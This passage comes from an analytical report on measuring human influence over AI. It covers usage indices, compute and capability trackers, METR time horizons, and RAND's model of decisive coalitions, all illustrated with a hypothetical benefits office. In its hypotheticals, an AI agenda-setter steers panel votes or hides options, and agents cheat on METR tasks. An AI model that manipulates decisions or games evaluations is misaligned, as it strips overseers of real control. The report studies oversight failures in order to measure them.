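Part of this gap could arise because people use Claude Code to build things that involve many choices, such as apps, while they use chat for explanations and translations. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, to people delegating more in Claude Code than in chat for the same tasks, and the rest to the different mix of outputs.

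Requests for blog posts are similar in chat, Cowork and Claude Code. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code has one human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a writer can reject the opening, change the argument and cut a claim she doesn't believe. If she gives only one prompt, Claude makes those choices unless she specified them in advance. She can still rewrite the post before publishing it, but Anthropic could not tell from its records whether she did.

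Part of the difference may come from the more capable models, because Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time of the earlier editions, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others. But among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This is reasonable, but people choose their product, and those who choose an agent may already be more willing to delegate, so moving a cautious caseworker to Claude Code might not reduce her 13 rounds to one.

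A difference of 0.37 is also less than a tenth of the distance from 1 to 5. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the last step could matter far more for human control. Publishing the share of conversations at each level would avoid this problem.

The June edition contains some evidence that people stay involved when the work is valuable. Anthropic sorted work conversations into three groups by the wages of the occupations that usually involve such tasks. In the best-paid group, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the lowest-paid group, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. So people were not withdrawing as Claude did more. Users may have taken some of the extra turns to correct mistakes, which is also a form of control.

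### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026, updated 26 October) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and expressing as sharing views or feelings without either aim. The data covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI publishes it under an open licence, set out in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), so outside researchers can follow each category's share of messages month by month.

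Researchers found in 2025 that nearly half of all ChatGPT prompts were "asking", more than were "doing". *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the use of Codex, OpenAI's newer agent, to which people mostly hand over work.

The distinction between asking and doing does not reliably show whether people keep a decision or delegate it. A caseworker in the benefits office who asks ChatGPT whether a family qualifies, and then enters the answer, has let ChatGPT decide the claim. OpenAI would count her message as asking, and Anthropic would probably count a similar conversation as learning, which belongs to augmentation. Her colleague who asks for a spreadsheet of this month's claims has delegated very little, yet OpenAI would count that message as doing.

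Signals also covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, which OpenAI acknowledges probably leads it to underrepresent business and technical use. The exclusion matters more as more people use agents. Suppose a sample of 100 messages consists of 50 asking, 40 doing and 10 expressing. If people move 20 of the doing messages to Codex, the sample shrinks to 80, and asking rises from 50% to about 63%. Readers would see a shift towards advice, even though people were asking for no more advice than before and were handing more work to agents.

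### Codex and the problem with tokens

OpenAI's Codex research and enterprise data cover the work missing from Signals. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a programming agent, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. It can inspect files, run commands and change things on a user's behalf. Johnston and colleagues measured how far three groups had moved from ChatGPT to Codex. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

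As of 11 June 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates) that individual users received from ChatGPT and Codex combined. The share was 63.3% for users in organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a similar figure of 64% for enterprise customers in June. The 63.3% and 64% figures both come from OpenAI's records, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the shares were calculated correctly than that they were interpreted correctly.

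Codex's share of use is much smaller when measured by people than by tokens. Fewer than 1% of active individual users and 17.3% of users in organisations had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Among engineers at customer organisations, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average user's tokens but 88.3% of all tokens generated.

A hypothetical team of four engineers illustrates this gap. Three use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each, while the fourth uses only Codex and generates 220,000. Codex's share of each engineer's tokens averages 25%, but its share of the team's total is 88% (220,000 of 250,000). Reporting only the 88% would suggest that engineers had switched to agents, although three of the four had never used one.

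Tokens are an even worse measure of how many decisions AI makes. If the benefits office's system decides 6,000 claims in a month and generates 50 tokens for each, it generates 300,000 tokens in all. If an agent rebuilds the office's website in the same month and generates 3 million, the website accounts for 91% of the tokens but none of the decisions on claims. Refusing a claim may take a single word. OpenAI warns that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, because a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. It still uses them as a proxy for how much work employees ask AI to take on, which is a more defensible use.

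Token counts indicate how much material people would have to check, which matters for oversight. At OpenAI, 28.6% of the staff who used Codex had at least five agents running at once at some point in a week, while about two thirds of users in organisations never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Because OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and unusual expertise, Johnston and colleagues treat their usage as a sign of what might come rather than as typical.

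*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Many have started building tools that show them what their agents are doing. These tools might catch important mistakes more reliably than reading would, but measuring the volume of output can't establish whether they do.

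OpenAI's enterprise data has the same gap. *Enterprise signals* describes leading companies as setting rules for what agents may do and how people review higher-risk decisions. It reports that 21% of users at those companies use plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical companies, but gives no comparable figure for reviews. It also reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold from February in legal departments and fivefold in engineering. Legal departments had very few users to begin with, and Johnston and colleagues found that the average legal user at customer organisations still got only 1.9% of their tokens from Codex.

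### How the average can change when nobody's behaviour does

A total that combines several products can change because the mix of products changes. For example, if 45% of chat sessions and 80% of agent sessions are automated, and agents make up 20% of a developer's sessions, then 52% of all sessions are automated. If new customers who prefer agents raise the agent share to 40%, the total rises to 59%, even though existing customers behave as before.

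total automation = chat's share of traffic × chat's automation share + agents' share of traffic × agents' automation share

Before: 0.80 × 45% + 0.20 × 80% = 52%

After: 0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 80% = 59%

The total rises by seven points without any change in how people use either product. It could also rise while both products became less automated. If automation fell to 43% in chat and 78% among agents, the total with the new mix would still be 57%, five points above its starting point.

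Price statisticians deal with a similar problem by pricing the same basket of goods each time. A developer could do the same by publishing each product's automation share, along with a total that holds the mix of products at last year's proportions. In the example, that total would stay at 52%. Another approach is to compare products on matched tasks. Johnston and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2026) that did this for two products from the AI company Perplexity and found that the more autonomous one did substantially more of the work.

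However, the fixed-mix figure should not replace the ordinary one. If the benefits office's own caseworkers move the same letters from chat to an agent, they have handed over more, and holding the mix constant would hide the change that a dashboard needs to show. The developer could only tell the two cases apart by following the same users over time, which Anthropic and OpenAI could do but outside researchers could not.

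The mix of users also changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports Anthropic's finding that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to just hand over an instruction. Anthropic had expected the opposite. People may learn to collaborate, or those who preferred to hand everything over may have stopped using Claude. Either way, a wave of new users would temporarily raise the automation share even if no individual delegated more.

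Such a wave may have arrived in February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic points to winter breaks at schools and universities and to more casual users signing up, and Business Data Solutions adds that the sampling period overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. The automation share still fell by a percentage point, so if the newcomers behaved as other new users do, something else must have outweighed their effect.

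The unit of counting also affects the measured automation share. Suppose a sample contains one chat conversation and one agent job consisting of nine API calls. Agents make up half of the sample if jobs are counted, but 90% if records are counted. With the automation shares from the example, the total would be 62.5% when counting jobs and 76.5% when counting records. The growth of Claude Code in the API sample makes this a practical problem.

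### What the records can support

Each index describes one company's customers. Computing and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of employment in the United States, but tasks from those occupations make up roughly a third of Claude.ai conversations. A change in the automation share could therefore come largely from programmers and be no guide to how caseworkers use AI. Agreement between companies gives a little more reason to think a pattern holds beyond one company's customers. Anthropic found that people in poorer countries use Claude relatively more for coursework and people in richer countries use it relatively more for personal matters, and it notes that Microsoft research found a similar pattern for AI use at school and for leisure.

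The companies also choose what to measure, and they sell the products being measured. OpenAI says typical firms have meaningful room to deepen their use of AI, then suggests using more of its features. This commercial interest may help explain why OpenAI gives a statistic for plugins but not for reviews, though it doesn't make the token counts wrong. Anthropic's index has a further weakness because a Claude model judges Claude's work, including whether it succeeded. In November 2025, the model rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records as successful. The API figure may be low partly because some records are fragments of longer jobs. If it is roughly right, many automated requests fail, and the records don't show who notices the failures.

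The most serious limit for a dashboard of human influence is that the records don't cover what happens after the conversation ends. If the benefits office ran its system through Anthropic's API, each of the 6,000 claims it settles in the second year would appear as at least one record, probably a directive one. The records would not show which 600 claims staff looked over before payment and which 5,400 nobody checked. They also would not show whether the office had stopped replacing caseworkers who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) had to draw on interviews at 58 companies for its findings that people there saw few layoffs but less hiring, and that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI.

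Usage records capture the details and timing of AI use much better than surveys do. A manager who says that her staff "work closely with AI" may not know whether they send it 13 messages or one, and the staff might not remember. Anthropic can count the messages and compare the same kind of document across two products, over a very large number of conversations. Its records also closely track the effects of outside events. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on the 16th they dropped sharply. A yearly survey would miss a change that fast, and an employer who switched from chat to agents in March could have finished the transition before the next questionnaire arrived.

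Both companies release aggregated data, and Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. But outsiders can't tell from aggregates whether a model classified a conversation correctly. Whenever Anthropic changes the model that classifies conversations, it could also run the new sample through the old model, as it did in September 2025, and publish both results. It could also ask users who send feedback for permission to show their conversations to an independent team. If that team classified about 2,000 of them by hand, it could estimate the automation share among them to within roughly two percentage points, which is enough to detect a four-point error in the model's estimate.

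## Trackers of computing power and AI capability

Usage records describe work that people have already handed to AI. How much more they could hand over depends on what AI systems can do, and access to computing power largely determines who can build and run the strongest systems. Epoch AI publishes estimates of both capability and computing power, while METR focuses on capability.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

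Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI records the total if the developer publishes it, and otherwise usually estimates it in one of two ways.

One way is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed they reach in practice. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for memory or for the network, so utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

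2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The other way is to count the operations from the size of the model and its data. For most language models, a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce an output and four more to calculate the adjustment. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once through 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the parameter and token counts, because the chip method usually requires guessing utilisation.

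Both methods need figures that the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 generally keep secret: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the number of chips and how long they ran. Without them, Epoch AI must rely on second-hand reports or estimate compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. Its least certain category, which includes its estimate for GPT-4, has a 90% range of 31 times in either direction, so an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP has a range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI also advises researchers studying whether more compute improves scores to leave out the estimates based on benchmarks, since the reasoning would be circular.

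OpenAI has begun to publish perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but it is a poor substitute for the missing figures. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

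### Data centres and the people who own them

Chips need buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide than a parameter count. Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of connected AI chips, lists each cluster's performance, chip type, location, and estimated cost and power draw. To estimate power draw, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by the number of chips, by 1.82 for the rest of the server hardware, and by a further factor for cooling and other losses. For example, 100,000 H100 chips rated at 700 watts each would draw about 138 megawatts if that last factor were 1.08. Anyone who knows how much power a data centre can draw can reverse this calculation to estimate how many chips it could run.

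Ownership matters more as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's analysis of past models, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. The biggest contribution came from the number of chips, which grew 1.7-fold, followed by the length of training runs at 1.5-fold and the speed of the hardware at 1.4-fold. Using more chips favours whoever can pay for them. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's data, companies own 80% of AI supercomputers and the government share has declined. Somebody should check the 80% figure against the original data before it goes on a dashboard. It also doesn't show how many companies share that 80%.

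A better indicator would be the effective number of owners, which economists calculate as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four companies each own a quarter of the chips, the effective number is 4. If one owns 70% and the other three own 10% each, it falls to 1.9, although there are still four companies.

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power the leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes this from how much they own. A developer that rents all its chips would be missing from a ranking of owners, even though it chooses what the chips compute. The owner can still raise the rent or end the contract, so a dashboard should include the series on both use and ownership.

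These series measure how influence is distributed among people. If two companies owned most of the world's chips, the council in the benefits office example would have little bargaining power with its AI supplier, and the supplier would have little with the chip owners, but people would still run both companies. Ownership could also be spread across a thousand firms whose directors all approve whatever their AI systems recommend. The effective number of owners would then be high even as people lost influence over AI. Concentration therefore belongs on the dashboard as a separate indicator. It is directly relevant to the objection that a small elite would keep power while most people lost it.

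### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track capability for long, because the best models eventually score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time, and picks the values that best reproduce the actual scores. In simplified form:

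expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here, s is how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model with capability six points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 65%.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The order of the top two models therefore depends on the type of work, and nobody has calculated an ECI for work on housing claims.

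It is also unclear how much capability a point represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so a straight line on a chart doesn't show that progress is steady. Measured progress also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

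### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures AI capability in a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses other evidence, such as experts' estimates. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and has people review any runs that look like cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A simple curve of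 this kind is:

chance of success = horizon ÷ (horizon + length of task)

With a horizon of two hours, the agent has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 33% for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. METR's real curves can be steeper or flatter than this one.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so if a caseworker needs 40 minutes for a housing claim, an office that settles 10,000 claims a month is still doing a 40-minute task. The office's difficulty is reliability. On the simple curve, even an agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail about 1.6% of 40-minute tasks, or about 160 wrong decisions a month. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon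 because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Readings above 16 hours

METR can find the 50% point reliably only if its collection includes enough tasks that a model fails. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limit of its ability, and the confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

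METR published an update on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

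Models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the November pace.

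In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were more difficult. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

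### Benchmark tasks and office work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no dealings with other agents and few tasks with penalties for mistakes. Handling a benefits claim, by contrast, can involve a confused applicant and contradictory payslips, and a family wrongly refused may lose its home before anybody corrects the mistake.

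Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Those tasks are much shorter than a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes long at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

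Part of the gap arises because the people METR chose are new to each task and so take longer than a company's experienced staff. Naam says this could account for as much as a tenfold difference. He also argues that the gap is growing, but OpenAI's figures are weaker evidence of this. On the simple curve above, a rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means the horizon nearly tripled in seven months. At METR's latest pace, it would have nearly quadrupled. The benchmarks seem to overstate the level of capability much more than its growth, at least at success rates near 50%. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate, which matters more to an office that can't tolerate many mistakes.

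### From capability to lost control

On a dashboard of human influence, AI capability would indicate roughly the most work that organisations could delegate to AI and still have done well. Organisations can delegate more than that. For example, a council can hand its claims to a system that decides them badly.

Like the OECD's capability indicators, these series can give early warning. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon grows from one hour to 40 hours in about 19 months. The benefits office could get a more relevant warning by giving each new model the same 200 old claims with known answers and recording how many it gets right. Neither warning would cover the AI developers, since METR publishes horizons only for public models. A commentator quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the companies have more powerful models they have not released.

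Several more steps separate a capable AI system from people losing control. The table shows these steps through the office's second year.

| Step | In the benefits office | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can settle straightforward claims | Epoch AI and METR, indirectly |
| Adoption | The office buys the system | Surveys of organisations |
| Delegation | The system settles 6,000 of 10,000 claims | The office's records |
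| Weak oversight | Nobody checks 5,400 of them before payment | The office's records |

Suppose a neighbouring city buys the same system, but its caseworkers still work out every claim themselves and use the system only to draft letters. The ECI and the time horizon are the same for both cities, but the number of unchecked AI decisions is 5,400 in the first and zero in the second. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

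Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition will soon push the second city through the remaining steps. Researchers could test this by tracking capability and delegation for the same job in many cities. If delegation usually rose within a year or two of AI becoming good enough, capability would be a useful leading indicator of delegation. If many cities kept their caseworkers in charge for years without being much worse off, competitive pressure would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

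## What the trackers leave out about human control

The four kinds of tracker cover different subjects, but they have nearly the same gaps. In the table, "partly" means that a tracker has figures that are relevant to a question but don't answer it.

| Tracker | What AI can do | How much people use it | What it decides | Who reviews it | Whether review works | Whether people can reverse the result |
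|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Measured | Measured | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OECD.AI | Measured | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Developers' usage indices | Partly | Measured | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Compute and capability trackers | Measured | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. Stanford HAI has a "partly" for decisions because it reports how widely organisations deploy agents. OECD.AI has one because readers can filter its incidents by autonomy, although incidents are a small and unusual sample of AI decisions. They are also a poor guide to use, because they cover only cases where something went wrong. Anthropic can count how often a user sends a draft back, which is a kind of review, but its records end when the user closes the window. Epoch AI estimates how much computing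 power developers use to run their models, which indicates use only loosely.

The last two columns are empty for every tracker. Publishers can run a benchmark on their own computers, and developers can count messages on their own servers. But testing whether review works in the benefits office requires knowing the right answer to a sample of claims and seeing what the staff did when the system got them wrong. Testing whether the office could go back to deciding claims by hand requires making it try. Both tests need the office's cooperation, which it may have reasons to refuse. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that companies have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them, and suggest that external reviews and audit standards may be necessary. Officials also have other numbers that are easier to get. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency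 can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* raises the question of whether government agencies are measuring speed and productivity while ignoring a long-term decline in vigilance. The benefits office could report claims settled per day from its first week with the system, while a decline in vigilance might take a year to appear.

Capability scores can't stand in for measures of human control, because better AI may make human review worse. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as a system takes over more of the thinking, its reviewers have less first-hand command of the work and catch fewer of its mistakes. On GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. These scores show that AI has overtaken experts on exam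 questions, but they don't measure how well people review its work.

Weaker review can also coincide with fewer wrong decisions. Suppose an office's staff review all 6,000 claims that its AI system settles in a month. The system gets 300 wrong and staff catch 60% of those, so 120 wrong decisions go out. A better system gets 60 wrong, and staff who are out of practice catch only 20% of those, so 48 go out. But if a faulty update pushes the errors back up to 300, the same staff will let 240 through. Someone who saw only the system's accuracy before the update would not know that the office had become more vulnerable to such a failure.

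### Why adoption is not disempowerment

Trackers have plenty of data on adoption, but rising AI use does not necessarily mean that human influence is falling. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that using AI can also give people more power.

Suppose a housing charity in the same city starts using a chatbot to help refused claimants write appeals, and the number the charity files rises from 50 a month to 100. Those claimants have gained influence, because many could not have written an appeal alone. Meanwhile, the council uses AI to settle claims without a caseworker. A survey would record both changes in the same way, as one more organisation using AI.

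However, individual gains don't rule out a collective loss. The charity's 100 appeals might reach an office that answers them with another AI system, and the claimants might win no more often than before. Boudreaux, one of the two researchers behind the RAND study of human agency, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that he can now write apps and build simulations, which he never expected to be able to do. He feels that AI has in many ways increased his agency. But his study is about whether groups of people can still decide things together, and being able to build more apps doesn't give a researcher more votes.

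One response is to define power formally. The post suggests trying a definition from AI research that measures, roughly, how well an agent could achieve a wide range of possible goals from its current position. It also warns that this definition could overstate people's power, because people can't use an option without knowing what it does. For example, if an AI system handed someone a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons, that person would have enormous power by this definition but hardly any in practice.

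### Signs that people are losing influence

The post therefore proposes people's ability to predict a system's behaviour as one sign of whether they are empowered. An artist who can carry out a particular vision for a picture has power over the result, while somebody who prompts an image generator and picks the best of twenty pictures is closer to a curator. A commenter added that a piano makes composing far easier than singing does, whereas writing sound waves in code allows any sound but doesn't empower most musicians in the same way.

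The benefits office could test this by asking caseworkers to predict the system's decision on 50 claims before they see it. The result needs adjusting for easy guesses. If the system approves 80% of claims, a caseworker who always predicts "approve" will be right 80% of the time without understanding anything. A simple adjustment is:

predictive skill = (share predicted correctly − share correct by guessing) ÷ (100% − share correct by guessing)

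A caseworker who predicts 84% correctly has a skill of 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. For comparison, the office would also need to know how well caseworkers could predict one another. The post refers to important attributes of a system's behaviour, so people don't need to foresee everything. For example, a councillor who votes to raise the income limit needs to predict that more families will be paid, but not which ones.

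Another sign is that people report being disempowered. These reports are easy to collect, but they depend on when people are asked. In a study of Claude conversations, Anthropic found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. It also found that potentially disempowering conversations were becoming more common. Scores on a satisfaction survey at the end of each chat could therefore rise while people lost influence, so it would be better to ask again a month later.

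Even a considered answer may not settle whether people have control. Another commenter asked whether the people of the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's novels, are empowered, pets or both, since they live very well but have no power over the machines that run it. A survey of them would presumably find them content. Self-report is better evidence of how people feel about their position than of what they could change. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux similarly says that losing agency might feel like convenience or relief. He writes down his own ideas before consulting a model because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

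The post's last sign is rubber-stamping, in which people approve AI decisions without really judging them. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person is there to tick a box and the design gives that person no real chance to disagree. They conclude that having a human in the loop doesn't demonstrate meaningful supervision. The post suggests sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do, which is the idea behind a seeded-error test.

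A commenter agreed that such tests would probably catch many failures, but thought they would concentrate on errors that are easy to anticipate and plant. The tests would also miss institutions that don't act on the errors their staff find, because they fear liability or respond slowly. For example, a caseworker might notice that the system counts a child's disability payments as income. She reports it, but the council's lawyers advise against reopening old claims because that would admit fault. The system repeats the mistake for seven months. The caseworker would pass a test of whether she notices errors, but the families would be no better off than if she had missed this one. If an office detects 80% of errors and corrects half of those, it corrects only 40% of all errors.

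### RAND's model of collective agency

All three signs concern individuals or a single institution's staff. Moon and Boudreaux instead model how a group decides. Their model uses decisive coalitions, which are the sets of participants able to settle the outcome.

The RAND study proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if any member left. If a five-member panel needs three votes to make a decision, any three members form a minimal coalition. Four members are also decisive, but their coalition isn't minimal because it would still be decisive if one left.

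Suppose the benefits office has an appeals panel of five people that decides by majority, and the council gradually gives their seats to AI systems. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the panel always has ten minimal coalitions, but their composition changes as AI systems replace people.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average number of humans per coalition |
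|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

The average falls by the same amount each time, but the third seat matters most. With two AI members, the three remaining people can still win any vote if they agree. With three, the AI members can win on their own, and the two remaining people need an AI member's support. An indicator that showed only the average would hide this change, as would one that showed only the size of the minimal coalitions, which is three in every row. That size would fall to two if the council cut the panel to three people without adding any AI.

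The table treats the AI members as independent. If all of them run the same model from the same supplier, they may vote alike nearly every time. Three identical AI members are in effect one member with three votes, enough to decide every appeal, so the ten minimal coalitions reduce to one. Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, and the panel could reach that state with two people still on it.

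But recognising the end state requires knowing who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are. A human dictator is also a single minimal coalition. So is a panel of five people who must all agree, and few would say that those five had lost their agency.

For high-stakes areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure, the study recommends that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The appeals panel could have two AI members if every decisive coalition had to include at least one person, but only one AI member if every decisive coalition had to include at least two people.

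AI systems can also take influence from people by controlling the agenda, which is harder to count. Suppose all five panel members are human and they have three ways to settle an appeal: full payment, part payment or a fresh assessment. Two members prefer them in that order. Two prefer part payment, then a fresh assessment, then full payment. The fifth prefers a fresh assessment, then full payment, then part payment. Full payment beats part payment by three votes to two, part payment beats a fresh assessment by four to one, and a fresh assessment beats full payment by three to two. An AI system that schedules the votes can therefore produce any of the three results, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. For example, if the panel first chooses between full and part payment, full payment wins that vote and then loses to a fresh assessment.

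All ten minimal coalitions are still entirely human, so a count of seats would show no loss of human control. The system could also leave out an option altogether, and Boudreaux warns in the RAND interview that people would not know about options they never saw. The council could check for this by recording everything the system screens out and sending the panel a random 20 of the excluded appeals each month. If the panel would have upheld eight of them, the system was deciding the outcome of some appeals as well as the schedule.

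### What the model needs and assumes

To apply the model to a real office, researchers would need a list of everyone and everything that takes part in a decision, the rule that combines their views, and a record of the options that never reached them. They would also need past votes to see which members vote together. A council's appeals panel might have all of this in its minutes, but a bank that approves loans through a chain of software, analysts and managers may have no written account of who can overrule whom.

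Boudreaux suggests watching trends that are easier to collect: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own because it falls both when the system improves and when people stop checking. Comparing it with the system's error rate makes it informative. If independent checks find that the system is wrong on 5% of claims and staff override 1%, staff have caught at most a fifth of the errors. If the system is wrong on 1%, the same override rate could mean that staff caught every error.

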